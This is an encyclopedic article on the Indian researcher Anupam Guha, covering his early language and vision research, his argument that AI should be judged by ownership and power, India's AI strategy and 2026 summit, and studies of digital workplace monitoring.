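# Anupam Guha on AI, Labour and Indian AI Policy

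## From language research to AI policy

Anupam Guha studies AI policy and AI's effects on labour at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, as an assistant professor in its Ashank Desai Centre for Policy Studies. Guha trained as a computer scientist and first published on computer vision and computational linguistics, the study of human language by computer. Guha's later work is in political economy, the study of how ownership, work and state power shape who gains and loses from economic change. In it, Guha mainly argues that people should judge AI by who owns it and whom it gives power over, and that India needs binding law rather than ethics principles.

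Guha took a master's degree at Georgia Tech in Atlanta in August 2010, with Ellen Yi-Luen Do as adviser, and then went to the University of Maryland for a doctorate in computer science. Yiannis Aloimonos, from the university's computer vision laboratory, and Jordan Boyd-Graber, a language researcher, supervised the doctorate. Guha's home page, last updated in December 2016, has nothing about policy and lists Guha as looking for an academic or industrial job from autumn 2017 in computational linguistics, computer vision or a related part of AI. Guha finished the doctorate in 2017 and later joined IIT Bombay, where Guha's earliest students entered the master's programme in public policy in 2019. The Centre for Responsible AI's *Anupam Guha* page for 2026 lists the Bombay post and an associate faculty fellowship at the centre, which belongs to IIT Madras.

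The earliest Maryland papers, from 2013 and 2014, came out of robotics research. With Yezhou Yang, Cornelia Fermüller and Aloimonos, Guha worked on how a machine might interpret people's actions when they handle objects. From 2015 the subject was reference, or how a reader or a program identifies what a phrase is about.

### What a phrase refers to

Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same person, thing or event. *Removing the Training Wheels* (Guha, Iyyer and colleagues, 2015) introduced it with the sentence "Monsieur Poirot assured Hastings that he ought to have faith in him", taking "he" to be Hastings and "him" to be Poirot. Guha's doctoral dissertation, *Data and Methods for Reference Resolution in Different Modalities* (2017), used the same sentence with Marty and Doc Brown, but took "he" to be Marty, the speaker, and "him" to be Doc Brown. Grammar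 allows both readings and rules out only that the two pronouns refer to the same person. Readers choose between the two readings using what they know about the people.

In quiz bowl, an American trivia game, a question consists of several sentences that describe the answer without naming it, and the clues get easier as the question goes on. In the slides for their conference talk, Guha and colleagues marked up a question whose answer is the Hanseatic League. The question first refers to the League as "this entity", which made a military pact called the Tohopesate, and then as "it", which was harassed by the forces of the pirate Klaus Stortebeker. Later the League is "this group", which forced a Danish king to sign the Treaty of Stralsund, then "this polity", which set up trading posts in Novgorod and London, and in the last line "this Northern European trading league".

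A program has to put all of these phrases, which researchers call mentions, into one cluster. The word "it" could as easily mean the pact, the nearer noun, but a human reader rules that out because pirates attack ships and towns, not treaties. "This group" is harder to resolve because two other groups, the pirate bands called the Likedeelers and the Victual Brothers, come in between. To connect the phrase to the start of the question, a reader has to know or guess that pirates could not have dictated terms to Valdemar IV. Once the mentions are linked, a clue attached to any one counts as evidence about all of them.

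Guha and colleagues thought the field had avoided such cases because of the text it used. The standard collection, OntoNotes, held news reports, broadcasts, blogs and newsgroups, all of which they called "newswire". Journalists introduce people by their full names and limit the number of characters in a sentence so that readers can easily tell who is who. OntoNotes had fewer coreferring mentions per sentence than the quiz questions (2.1 against 3.7). It also had fewer nested mentions, where one phrase sits inside another, as in "one poet from this country" (0.25 against 1.16).

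To build an alternative, they wrote a web application in which users highlight a phrase and press a number to assign it to a cluster. They advertised it to quiz players before a national tournament, with a leaderboard and prizes, and 76 people labelled 615 questions within a month. Each question took about 15 minutes, too long to label all of the roughly 7,000 available literature questions, so the team used active learning to choose among them. They trained several models on different parts of a small labelled set, had people label the question on which the models' predictions varied most, and trained again. The finished dataset has 400 questions and 9,471 mentions. Volunteers labelled 150 of the questions, with at least four people labelling each and an author checking the result, and the authors labelled the other 250.

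The test ran the Berkeley system, then a widely used coreference program, on the new material. It was scored by F1, which combines the share of a program's links that are right with the share of the right links it finds, on a scale of 0 to 100. The Berkeley system scored 66.4 on OntoNotes. On quiz questions, its better version scored 38.32 after training on news, and training on the quiz questions themselves raised that only to 42.35. Some of this shortfall is to be expected from a small training set, since OntoNotes has about nineteen times as much text. The result of a much simpler program using the same 400 questions is more telling.

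That program worked in two steps. First, a sequence labeller went through the text word by word and marked where each mention began and ended, using the word itself, its part of speech, its grammatical role and whether it was a name. It reached an F1 of 72.7. Then a logistic regression classifier took every pair of mentions and predicted whether they referred to the same thing. It used the words in and around each mention, the distance between the two, and the similarity of their word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a separate program had learned from billions of words of text. The vector for "Russian" is closer to the one for "Dostoevsky" than to the one for "Hemingway", for example. The vectors gave the classifier a weak substitute for general knowledge and added about five points.

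When both systems used mentions found by the new labeller, the simple classifier did better than the Berkeley system on all nine of the paper's measures. With mentions marked by hand, it did better on five. The abstract's claim that state-of-the-art systems "underperform a simple classifier" is therefore better supported for the whole pipeline than for the linking step alone. The slides had a more modest claim, that the simple model "matches the state-of-the-art".

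Neither system was close to solving the problem. In a question about Ibsen's *Hedda Gabler*, the Berkeley system could not connect "that title character" with "the titular wife of George Tesman", though a reader does so at once. Guha and colleagues gave no human F1 score. The nearest figure is the 87 per cent agreement between their five most active volunteers and the team's own labels on twenty questions. That figure measures how well people followed the guidelines and is not comparable with an F1 score.

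### Paintings and comics

Guha used quiz questions whose answers are works of art to extend coreference from text to pictures. In one question about Holbein's *The Ambassadors*, "Frenchman", "a diplomat", "a man in black" and "George de Selve" all refer to the man on the right of the painting. In *A Distorted Skull Lies in the Bottom Center*, Guha, Iyyer and Boyd-Graber (2016) asked whether a computer could use such descriptions to pick the right work out of 128.

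They outlined 1,436 objects in the paintings by hand and sorted them into 8 broad and 52 narrow classes. Their method, ArtMatch, turned each cluster of phrases in the question into an averaged word vector and found the nearest object class, position and number. For example, it might match "winged creatures" above a scene to several humanoid figures at the top. ArtMatch then paired the objects from the question with the objects in each painting and chose the painting with the most pairs. They compared it with a text-only classifier trained on 503 other questions about the same paintings.

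The text-only classifier correctly named 59.4 per cent of the 128 paintings and ArtMatch 61.7 per cent, a difference of three paintings. Combining the two raised accuracy to 65.7 per cent. The methods failed on different questions, with ArtMatch solving 34 that the classifier missed and the classifier solving 31 that ArtMatch missed. The classifier mistook Dürer's *Melencolia I* for *Madonna with the Long Neck* because questions about both repeatedly mention a woman and cherubs, while ArtMatch identified it from the position of the geometric figures. ArtMatch worked from hand-drawn outlines, not the paintings themselves, and when the team tried automatic image labelling instead, accuracy fell to nearly random. The team reported no human score.

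The comics study was much larger, and Guha had a smaller part in it, as third of seven authors. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2016) collected 3,948 American comic books from 1938 to 1954 and cut them into about 1.2 million panels for *The Amazing Mysteries of the Gutter*, which appeared at a leading computer vision conference in 2017. The gutter is the blank strip between panels. Much of a comic's action happens there, unseen, and readers have to infer it, a process the cartoonist Scott McCloud called closure. Members of the team examined 250 pairs of consecutive panels and judged that 92 per cent of the panels needed both the words and the picture to convey the point.

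Three tasks tested whether a neural network could make such inferences. Given three panels as context, the network had to choose the next panel's text, choose its picture, or match two lines of dialogue to two speech balloons. The text and picture tasks each had an easy version, with wrong answers drawn from anywhere in the collection, and a hard version, with wrong answers from nearby pages, where the same characters and colours recur. The researchers did a hundred items of each task themselves to get a human baseline.

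| Task | Chance | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the text (hard version) | 33.3% | 61.0% | 84% |
| Choose the picture (hard version) | 33.3% | 63.2% | 88% |
| Match dialogue to balloons | 50.0% | 70.9% | 87% |

A hundred items is a small sample, and the people answering had designed the tasks, but that can't explain gaps of 16 to 25 points. The detailed results give less support to the paper's main thesis, that a program must combine words and pictures to follow a comic. Combining them helped with choosing the text, but the network that saw only pictures scored best on the other two tasks. Seeing the preceding panels added only 1.4 points on the hard text task, where a network without them scored 59.6 per cent. Iyyer and colleagues found examples where the network had picked words that named something visible, such as a line about a creek for a panel that seemed to have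 a creek in it.

These results are now out of date because a current multimodal model can take a whole quiz question, painting or comics page as input and answer in ordinary language, without a separate mention detector or hand-drawn outlines.

In the dissertation, Guha presented the quiz and painting work, with a short account of the comics data, as parts of one problem. Guha named the shortage of suitable data as the dissertation's central theme. Another chapter covered film scripts, which may refer to an abstraction, such as tragedy, that no single phrase names. It built on *Feuding Families and Former Friends*, a paper by Mohit Iyyer, Guha and others on relationships between fictional characters, which won a best paper award in 2016. Guha and Ferhan Ture of Comcast, where Guha had been an intern, tested the resulting model on film recommendation. It performed better than two simple baselines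 and one established method that uses viewers' ratings, but worse than another such method.

### The turn to policy

These papers show little sign of Guha's later politics. Guha and colleagues did call the reliance on news text a "monoculture", and in the dissertation Guha traced it to decisions made for a 1995 conference, which had discouraged research on other kinds of reference ever since. This was a complaint about how institutions steer a science, but it concerned the variety of language in the data. The papers don't discuss who owned the data or profited from it, and the further research Guha proposed was all technical, such as better word vectors and coreference between events. The record doesn't show why Guha later changed subject.

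Guha's move into AI policy was gradual. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper with Satyam Mohla and others on finding burn scars in images of the Amazon rainforest. A year later Mohla, Bishnupriya Bagh and Guha presented a workshop paper on the gendered impact of the AI industry. By then Guha had the first of his three funded projects on AI and society, "A Study in Intelligence: Mapping the Impact of AI on Indian Labour", which ran from 1 February 2021 to 31 January 2024 on a seed grant of 2 million rupees. It is the largest of the three and the only one to last longer than a year.

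The next was a consultancy for Digital Futures Lab, worth 600,000 rupees, from 2 September to 31 December 2022. Guha surveyed computing education in India for Mozilla's Responsible Computer Challenge. From 1 August 2023 to 31 July 2024, Guha received another 600,000 rupees for "Trust and Public AI: A Policy Analysis", a project for the Trust Lab at IIT Bombay. Including the earlier sums, the total is 3.2 million rupees. Guha's research topics from this period include digital Taylorism (the management of workers by software that records, measures and scores their actions) and the forces that shape public and academic discussion of AI.

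Guha, who had completed a doctorate in natural language processing six years earlier, returned to the field as a critic in 2023. *Socio-economic landscape of digital transformation & public NLP systems* (Mohla and Guha, 2023) reviewed the technology's social and economic setting, starting from the premise that a wave of digital reform had brought several such systems into public use.

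## Power, ownership and India's national AI strategy

By 2018, a year after finishing the doctorate, Guha was arguing publicly that AI is a political subject. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a two-part Newsclick interview that seems to date from that year, Guha and the site's editor-in-chief, Prabir Purkayastha, discussed whether a technical understanding of AI is enough to judge its effects on society. Guha summarises the interview as being about the politics of AI and "the perils of solutionism". Solutionism means treating a social or political problem as one that a technical product can fix.

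Guha states the argument most fully in the abstract of a talk he gave on 15 January 2019 at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), a research institute under India's finance ministry. The abstract is two dense paragraphs long and has conclusions but few examples.

### From bias to ownership

In his abstract *Critique of and Alternatives to the Extractive Imagination of AI*, Guha wrote that companies were offering "AI solutions" with too little debate about what counts as AI or whether the problems were technological at all. Because these companies took existing economic relations for granted, he argued, they could imagine AI only as "accelerant and property", something that someone owns and uses to speed up what they already do. He expected this to worsen inequality and make insecure work permanent.

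Guha thought AI's critics mostly accepted the same premises. They looked for bias in a system or asked its makers to reveal how it worked, but ignored who owned it and what power it gave its owners. In Guha's view, this did harm by legitimising solutionism and by blaming technology for sociological problems. It legitimised solutionism presumably because complaining that a product is biased implies that an unbiased version would be acceptable.

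Hiring software illustrates the point, though the example isn't Guha's. Suppose a company buys a program to rank job applicants, and an audit finds that it ranks women lower because it learned from records of the company's past hiring, which included few women. The vendor corrects the scores, but the company still owns the records, chooses what to use the program for and sets the pay. People may also talk about faulty software when they should be talking about the company's hiring history. But some women who would have missed an interview now get one, and the auditor can still ask about pay. Whether criticism of bias displaces criticism of ownership depends on how campaigners, companies and legislators behave, and Guha's abstract gives no cases where it did.

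Two papers Guha co-wrote make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. *A Material Lens to Investigate the Gendered Impact of the AI Industry*, the 2021 workshop paper by Mohla, Bagh and Guha, argued that the industry affects gender mainly through material conditions, and less through the biased knowledge that most researchers were studying. *Thinking beyond Bias* (2024) traced hiring software and the surveillance of workers to the profit motive in both companies and state policy. Someone could accept all of this and still want the bias fixed. Both are position papers, so they argue that the material effects are larger but don't measure them.

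Guha extended the criticism to AI ethics in two lectures at a winter school of the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore. In a one-line summary of the first, on AI and "(the vacuity of) ethics", Guha calls ethics lacking as a framework and mentions existing standards and legal regimes. The second lecture gave a materialist account of AI, which starts from the labour, property and machinery behind the systems rather than their makers' stated principles. The short summaries don't explain Guha's reasoning. The usual argument, which fits Guha's preference for binding law, is that a company can reinterpret or drop its own principles whenever it likes, and people harmed by its software can't enforce them in court.

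### What Guha would put in its place

If ownership is the problem, policy has to deal with work, wages, property and public benefit. Guha's summary of another NIPFP talk, on AI and society, lists roughly the same topics. Guha gave more detail in an article with a University of Maryland byline, which a website later reposted as *Labour and Artificial Intelligence*, credited to "gotcha!". The article cites no research later than 2017, so it probably came before the talks.

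In the article Guha asked "who controls the AI?" and offered two possibilities, democratic control or control by corporate shareholders. Guha expected AI to replace much repetitive work and feared an economy in which a few monopolies owned the assets, AI managed them and everyone else paid rent. Some futurists call this neo-feudalism. Guha still thought the technology could increase production and "liberate labour" under different control.

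This explains why Guha rejected universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone. Its supporters proposed to fund it by taxing automation, as Bill Gates had suggested, or from public wealth such as land or oil. Guha objected that in its simple form UBI gives people money to spend but leaves "the control of vast productive forces" with an ever-smaller group. In the NIPFP abstract, Guha called UBI and robot taxes "band aid measures". The objection is stronger against a UBI funded by tax than one funded by public wealth, because the public already owns that wealth.

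Guha's alternative was to treat AI as a public good, by which he meant AI that the public funds and controls. Economists use the term more narrowly, for things like street lighting that are hard to exclude anyone from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The gotcha! article called for international cooperation on policy, large publicly funded research spread over many places, AI public works and education centred on AI. It didn't explain who would run these or how citizens would overrule the people in charge. That is a serious gap, because a government can use a system it owns against its citizens.

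In Newsclick's *AI*, published after ChatGPT appeared, an IT worker quoted Guha's proposal and tried to fill in some of the detail, combining it with the idea that the text and pictures used to train AI are unpaid labour. The writer proposed that nobody should profit from a dataset gathered from public sources without publishing it. A new labour bureau could fine companies that broke the rule, force them to release the data or recommend shutting down their models. Co-operatives or state-owned companies could build smaller models. These are one freelancer's suggestions, but they turn Guha's general complaint about data as property into rules that a legislature could debate.

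### The National Strategy of 2018

In June 2018, seven months before the NIPFP talk, the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, set out a very different approach in a discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The paper followed the finance minister's request for a national AI programme in the 2018–19 budget speech. It deliberately left out costs and details of execution, pending wider consultation.

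Its slogan was "AI for All", meaning that India should become a leader in AI and spread the gains widely. NITI Aayog chose five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transport. It picked them because it thought private companies alone wouldn't achieve what society needed there. McKinsey, for example, had ranked agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI, and NITI Aayog saw this as a possible reason companies had done so little in farming. It wanted India to aim for "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth".

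The paper also proposed India as an "AI Garage" for emerging and developing economies, which it said made up 40 per cent of the world. A company might develop and refine a tool in India for diagnosing tuberculosis early, then sell it in South East Asia or Africa. Indian IT firms already supplied technology abroad, and NITI Aayog expected them to do the same with AI.

NITI Aayog's main answer for workers who lost their jobs was reskilling, with private companies and colleges helping to design certificates that employers would value. It also wanted to promote new kinds of work such as data annotation, the labelling of examples that AI systems learn from, which it thought could absorb many of the workers made redundant by automation. On ethics, it proposed a council at each of its new research centres, a data protection framework and rules for individual sectors.

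The acknowledgements list Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey, Accenture and the Indian software industry's trade body, NASSCOM, as well as people from MIT, the Wadhwani Institute for AI and the company Videoken. Accenture is listed again for its "special contribution". It was also the source of several diagrams and the estimate that AI would raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035.

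Guha is not known to have discussed the National Strategy, so the following comparison applies Guha's argument to the document and is not Guha's own verdict.

Some of Guha's criticism closely fits NITI Aayog's strategy. He complained of a "narrative of inevitability", and NITI Aayog described its strategy as a way of guiding "an inevitable wave of change". He also questioned the treatment of data as property, while NITI Aayog proposed a National AI Marketplace where buyers and sellers would set prices for data, annotation and finished models. The strategy's executive summary ends with questions for society about managing data ethically, bridging the digital divide and choosing which innovations deserve public money, but it doesn't ask who should own the results.

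The charge of solutionism is only partly fair. In the chapter on health, NITI Aayog reported that India had 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, against a recommended 1, and that medical costs put about 63 million people at risk of poverty each year. Cancer patients from four northern and eastern states had travelled more than 1,800 kilometres on average to one Mumbai hospital. Software that reads scans could catch some of those cancers sooner and partly make up for the shortage of doctors, but it wouldn't cover the cost of treatment. NITI Aayog wrote elsewhere that such problems "can be most effectively solved" with technology like AI, which is close to what Guha criticised, but it also described current AI as improving existing processes rather than replacing them.

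NITI Aayog chose its sectors because markets had neglected them, so it did not leave everything to the market either. It differs from Guha on what the state should do next. NITI Aayog wanted government to be a "catalyst" that supports partnerships, provides infrastructure and creates demand by buying AI for its own needs. Under that plan, the public bears part of the cost and risk, but a private supplier can still own the product.

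Several of the companies in the acknowledgements sell AI chips, software or advice and would gain from faster adoption, though this doesn't prove that they wrote the recommendations. The headline growth estimate came from a consultancy with an interest in faster adoption. The estimate is for the whole economy and doesn't show who would receive the extra income.

### Two other critics

The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, welcomed the paper in 2018 but listed what was missing. It wanted regulatory tools for fairness, such as certification, discrimination impact assessments and investigations by a privacy regulator. It also wanted the public to be able to audit AI used by the government, especially where fundamental rights were involved. It doubted that industry could regulate itself, because India had no strong bodies to make companies comply, and preferred binding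 standards that a privacy commissioner would approve and enforce.

Guha thought this kind of criticism too narrow, but the centre went well beyond bias and transparency. It objected to the surveillance proposed for smart cities. It also raised questions of ownership, asking the government to stop companies from building monopolies by hoarding user data, calling for publicly funded research to follow open-source and open-data principles, and warning that widespread patenting could shut out small firms. It attacked the description of India as an "ideal test-bed" because the country had no comprehensive privacy law and Indians could become test subjects for technology with unknown effects.

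*The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy* (Aneja, 2019), which Chatham House published a month after Guha's talk, was closer to his views on power and labour. Urvashi Aneja warned that AI could lead to "a concentration and collusion of power". She also thought Indian data would give a distorted picture of society, because fewer than 30 per cent of the country's internet users were women and only 14 per cent of rural women owned a mobile phone. Doctors at an Indian hospital group had already warned that IBM's Watson might misdiagnose cancer patients because it had been trained on data from American patients.

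Aneja's case against reskilling was more specific than anything in Guha's abstract. She argued that a middle-aged worker with few skills would struggle to retrain quickly enough, and that India would have too few skilled jobs for its surplus of labour. She placed data annotation, which NITI Aayog had presented as a source of work, in a new class of low-skilled and badly paid jobs.

The Centre for Internet & Society and Aneja shared Guha's concern about power, and the abstract's description of AI criticism doesn't fit these two Indian critics well. The centre mostly wanted the state to regulate systems that others would build and sell, and Aneja wanted more thought about whether AI was technically feasible and socially viable in India. Guha instead wanted the public to control the systems and decide what they were for. His position goes further than theirs but is the least developed of the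 three, whereas a regulator could have started work on the centre's list straight away.

### Enforcement and speed

One reply to Guha rests on that practical advantage. A court can't easily rule on whether AI serves the right class of people, but it can rule on whether a lender's software rejects one group more often than another, if someone has tested the software and the law forbids the result. A private member's bill introduced in India's lower house in December 2025 would make bias audits compulsory, restrict the use of AI in surveillance and in screening job applicants, and set statutory penalties. The bill had not become law when NCAER's *Can India's AI promise reach everyone?* described it.

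The bill helps separate two complaints that Guha tends to make together, that ethics principles aren't binding and that bias is the wrong thing to concentrate on. A compulsory audit with penalties would address the first, but no audit could address the second, because the same company would still own the system after passing. Guha's case for law is therefore compatible with bias testing. The disagreement is over whether legislators who pass an audit law will go on to deal with ownership or consider the job done.

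Another reply is that waiting would do a poor country too much harm. If software can detect tuberculosis where there is no doctor, the patient benefits no matter who owns the software. The Takshashila Institution's *On Regulating AI* made this argument more generally in response to an article about AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and research. It said the article's recommendations would probably hold back India's contribution to AI and "severely restrict" the country's ability to benefit from it.

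This is a better argument against restrictive rules than against Guha, who wanted more AI research and more public use of AI. But it does apply to timing, because a public programme might take years to build something that a company could supply now. The delay would mean more deaths and lower farm incomes, which Guha doesn't address in his article. However, a government that quickly adopts a private system may find it hard to leave once its hospitals and records depend on it, and the owner can then raise the price. Which risk is greater will vary by service, and neither Guha nor Takshashila offered evidence that would settle it.

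### The IndiaAI Mission and the 2026 summit

In 2018 India's government had little AI to own or direct. In 2024 the AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* still described the country's efforts as "more reactive than strategic" and short of computing power and large models. The government launched the IndiaAI Mission that year to build up both. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that India now needed a competitiveness strategy alongside "AI for All".

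Under the mission, the government allocated about 2,000 crore rupees (20 billion) in grants to 12 labs for Indian models, according to the newsletter *3 Takeaways From the IndiaAI Summit*. One of them, the start-up Sarvam, trained its models with a core team of about 15 engineers and access to about 4,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI. Leading American and Chinese labs typically use 10 to 50 times as much hardware. Another grant recipient, BharatGen, launched a model with 17 billion parameters, and Gnani.ai demonstrated voice cloning in a dozen languages.

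The mission also pays for training. The government's press office, PIB, listed support for 500 doctoral scholars, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, and a programme that sent ten start-ups to an accelerator in Paris. PIB repeated the hope that AI would create millions of jobs in technology services.

Guha's list included both public research and AI education, so this is some movement in that direction. The state now decides which labs get grants and computing time, which gives it more influence than it had when it wrote a discussion paper. But grants do not make companies publicly owned. Sarvam and Gnani.ai are private firms, and private firms also own much of the hardware. Digital Watch's *India's AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale* records that the summit speakers who discussed "sovereign" infrastructure included the chief executive of Yotta, which builds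 large GPU facilities in India. The moderator came from NASSCOM, the trade body that had contributed to the 2018 strategy.

"Sovereign" here mostly means Indian. That may be what matters for national security or bargaining with foreign suppliers, but it matters much less for Guha's question, because an Indian shareholder is no more answerable to workers or patients than an American one. The terms attached to the grants would matter more: whether the public can use the models freely, whether the state gets a share of the profits, and who can refuse a particular use.

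The AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first in its international series to take place in the Global South. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026) reports that delegations from more than 80 countries and about 300,000 participants attended, and that the theme was "AI for All", the slogan from 2018. A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute (2026) warned that the summits' agenda "bends erratically to the will of individual state and corporate actors", though it also saw a chance for critics to challenge the usual framing.

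The language did change to some extent. BehanBox's *We Need to Remove the Halo Around AI* (2026) reported that companies, lobbyists, policymakers and researchers all talked about a future in which AI is a public good, but found evidence, specifics and the affected communities missing. Guha had used the phrase "public good" years before to argue against leaving AI to the market. In April 2026, The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* similarly argued that participatory and transparent processes should guide AI's direction, rather than markets dominated by a few technology companies.

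The summit work most relevant to Guha's argument came from a group of more than 30 countries on "democratizing AI resources". Carnegie India called this work one of the summit's most consequential outcomes. The group looked at how countries with very little computing power, data or models could get access to them. Access would let a public hospital in one of those countries run a model it couldn't have built, but the hospital would have no say over the price, the permitted uses or whether the owner withdraws the model unless the agreement included those rights.

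## AI at work: monitoring, automation and hidden labour

Guha asks who controls AI, and in most workplaces the answer is the employer, who chooses the software, keeps the data and decides what happens to people who score badly. Guha has often discussed AI at work, most fully in the paper "The Automated Workplace: Digital Taylorism in India", which Guha presented in an online discussion with the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The Leaflet reported the talk in *How does AI-surveillance at the workplace affect workers?* It took place on 9 April, in a year after the labour reforms of 2020 and before the data protection act of August 2023.

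### From the stopwatch to the webcam

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, described "scientific management" in a 1911 book. A manager split a job into separate motions, timed each with a stopwatch, picked the fastest sequence and made it the standard for everyone. Taylor's best-known example was a labourer, whom he called Schmidt, who loaded pig iron at Bethlehem Steel. By Taylor's account, Schmidt went from loading 12.5 tons a day to 47.5, while his pay rose by about 60 per cent, from $1.15 to $1.85. Chakramakkil Sathian noted in *Data-driven Management and Taylorist Fantasies* (2024) that Taylor still held that the interests of employer and worker were "one and the same".

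Guha told this history from the worker's side. In his account, workers ran much of the factory floor before Taylor, and professional managers then turned it into something like an army barracks. Guha said workers had not opposed the change, because employers had been setting pay arbitrarily and a measured day's work gave workers a basis for wage demands. That is only partly right, since moulders at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal went on strike over the stopwatch in August 1911, and Congress later stopped the army from spending money on time studies.

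Digital Taylorism uses software instead of a stopwatch to monitor workers. In Guha's account, it took hold in the 2000s in outsourcing firms such as call centres, which tried to record when employees sat down and when they left their cubicles. Machine learning, which finds patterns in data, then made much more of this information usable. Monitoring moved from the edges of the company to the inside, first through cameras with facial recognition, then through other biometric measurements, and finally through software said to read employees' emotions. The Leaflet's report gives no dates or numbers of firms for the later stages, so it shows the trend Guha saw but not how far Indian employers had followed it.

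Madhulika T, Sanjay and Vaidya (2025) found in *Digital Bosses* that Indian platforms use automated management extensively in ride hailing, food delivery, urban services and warehousing.

### Output and effort

Guha said that digital Taylorism had "nothing to do with productivity" and called it "an arbitrary terror mechanism to keep the employees constantly jumpy". Yet when someone asked why firms saw better results from it, Guha did not deny this, and replied that workers were under more strain and more wary of speaking out against their managers.

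An invented example shows how both statements could be true. Suppose a call centre installs tracking software, and output per hour rises by 10 per cent while its staff's effort rises by 15 per cent. Output per unit of effort then falls by about 4 per cent (1.10 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96). The company still records a gain because it pays for hours, not effort.

In the ordinary economic sense, then, this monitoring would be productive, and Guha's claim holds only if the workers' extra effort is counted against the rise in output. There are good reasons to count it, but effort is hard to observe. If nobody measures it, Guha could attribute any rise in output to strain, and no result could prove the claim wrong. The fairest test is to measure signs of strain, such as stress and resignations, alongside output.

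### What monitoring does to performance

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, combines earlier studies of electronic monitoring. The 2022 version covered 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. The average correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, or practically nothing. The correlation with stress was 0.11, which is small but in the direction Guha would expect. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

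An experiment in an online labour market had a similar result. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomly chose which workers to monitor and whether to explain the decision by reference to their past productivity. Surveillance did not significantly affect average performance, but workers produced less without the explanation.

*A Numbers Game* (Ranganathan and Benson, 2020) describes a pilot scheme in an Indian garment factory where gains and losses cancelled out, leaving an average effect of zero. From late 2012, workers on three of the factory's twelve production lines scanned a tag on each garment, and a screen showed them their running total. Management had picked the lines closest to the engineers' offices, a choice unrelated to the lines' productivity. The researchers compared daily efficiency from 2009 to 2014, measured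 as the time the factory allowed for a garment divided by the time it took.

| Production lines | Before | After | Change relative to lines without scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers, with scanners | 64.2% | 73.0% | +8.1 points |
| Trousers, without scanners | 59.4% | 60.1% | |
| Jackets, with scanners | 68.8% | 63.9% | −9.4 points |
| Jackets, without scanners | 57.5% | 62.1% | |

Across all twelve lines, the effect was not statistically different from zero. Trousers are simple to make, and the workers who made them treated the count as a game. One said that with a target of 75 pieces an hour, they could sometimes reach 80. A jacket takes about three times as long and its quality matters more, so a piece count measured the work poorly, and a supervisor described workers' feeling of "just being a number". Only one jacket line had scanners, so the evidence is thin, but the researchers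 found the same split between simple and complex tasks on the trouser lines.

The jacket result supports Guha's view that such measurement is often unscientific. The trouser result is harder for Guha to explain, because output rose without terror. Managers attached no rewards or penalties to the numbers, and supervisors didn't use them for discipline. Workers may still have been under strain, since Ranganathan and Benson described the solitary game as "binge working".

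Monitoring can also raise profits when someone acts on the data. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, fitted tracking devices to commuter minibuses in Kenya and chose at random which owners could see the data. Those owners changed their drivers' terms to get more effort and safer driving, and the owners' costs fell and profits rose. Some of that gain probably came from drivers working harder, but safer driving is an improvement even if the extra effort counts as a loss to drivers.

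The best evidence for strain comes from a Chinese electric car maker, although people rather than software did the monitoring. In *Money or Monitoring* (2025), Cai, Luo and Wang randomly assigned about 40 per cent of 79 small work stations to an extra weekly inspection for six weeks. The inspector rated every worker on a form, on the spot. New recruits at these stations got higher scores from their managers and more performance bonuses, but they were also more likely to quit. Recruiting and training replacements cost the company more than it gained from the inspections. A one-off bonus worth about half a month's pay reduced resignations and gained the company more than it cost.

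Guha's thesis is therefore too sweeping about output, since monitoring sometimes raises it, especially in simple jobs. The thesis is more convincing as a warning that employers may overlook the harm to workers that comes with the increase. In the car factory, the employer was eventually harmed too.

### Scores at an Indian IT firm

These experiments provide little evidence about office work in India, which was Guha's starting point. In late 2022 and early 2023, Chakramakkil Sathian interviewed staff at Merchador, a pseudonym for an IT services company in Bangalore. After the pandemic, one of its business units had combined three programs into a single performance score. One program logged time at the computer, another counted the software bugs each person fixed, and the third recorded completed training courses.

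Bug fixing made up 45 per cent of the score, with 10 per cent for the number of bugs fixed on time and 35 per cent for the client's comments. An auditor had to class every comment as positive or negative. One programmer, Radhika, received a comment from a client who had misunderstood her fix. She explained the fix and reworked it to make it clearer, but the auditor took the rework as a sign of failure and deducted points. Radhika got the penalty reversed by going to the client, and her manager reprimanded her for doing so.

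Managers could also influence the scores by choosing who got the easy bugs. Some did this to keep weaker staff from leaving, because managers would lose their own bonuses if people left mid-project. Employees spent time producing evidence of work. One project manager met Chakramakkil Sathian in a coffee shop while a script moved the manager's cursor at home. This fits Guha's description of arbitrary standards that appear scientific. But the study has no measure of output before and after the system, so the claim that it made people less productive rests on their own accounts.

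Merchador then fitted the scores to a bell curve. It rated the top 10 per cent of workers as exceeding all expectations, the next 10 per cent as exceeding some, and the next 60 per cent as meeting them. The remaining 20 per cent went into the lowest group and were most at risk of losing their jobs. Someone had to be in that group even if everyone did excellent work. One manager told a worker whose contract was ending that he had done fine but his teammates had done better.

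Chakramakkil Sathian's explanation differs from Guha's. Managers learned little about the work from the scores, but the scores gave the company a list of people it could press to resign whenever orders from abroad fell, without the cost and legal formalities of redundancy. On this account, the company wants a workforce it can shrink cheaply, and fear is partly a by-product. A more accurate score wouldn't help the bottom fifth, and this supports Guha's focus on power better than the claim about terror does.

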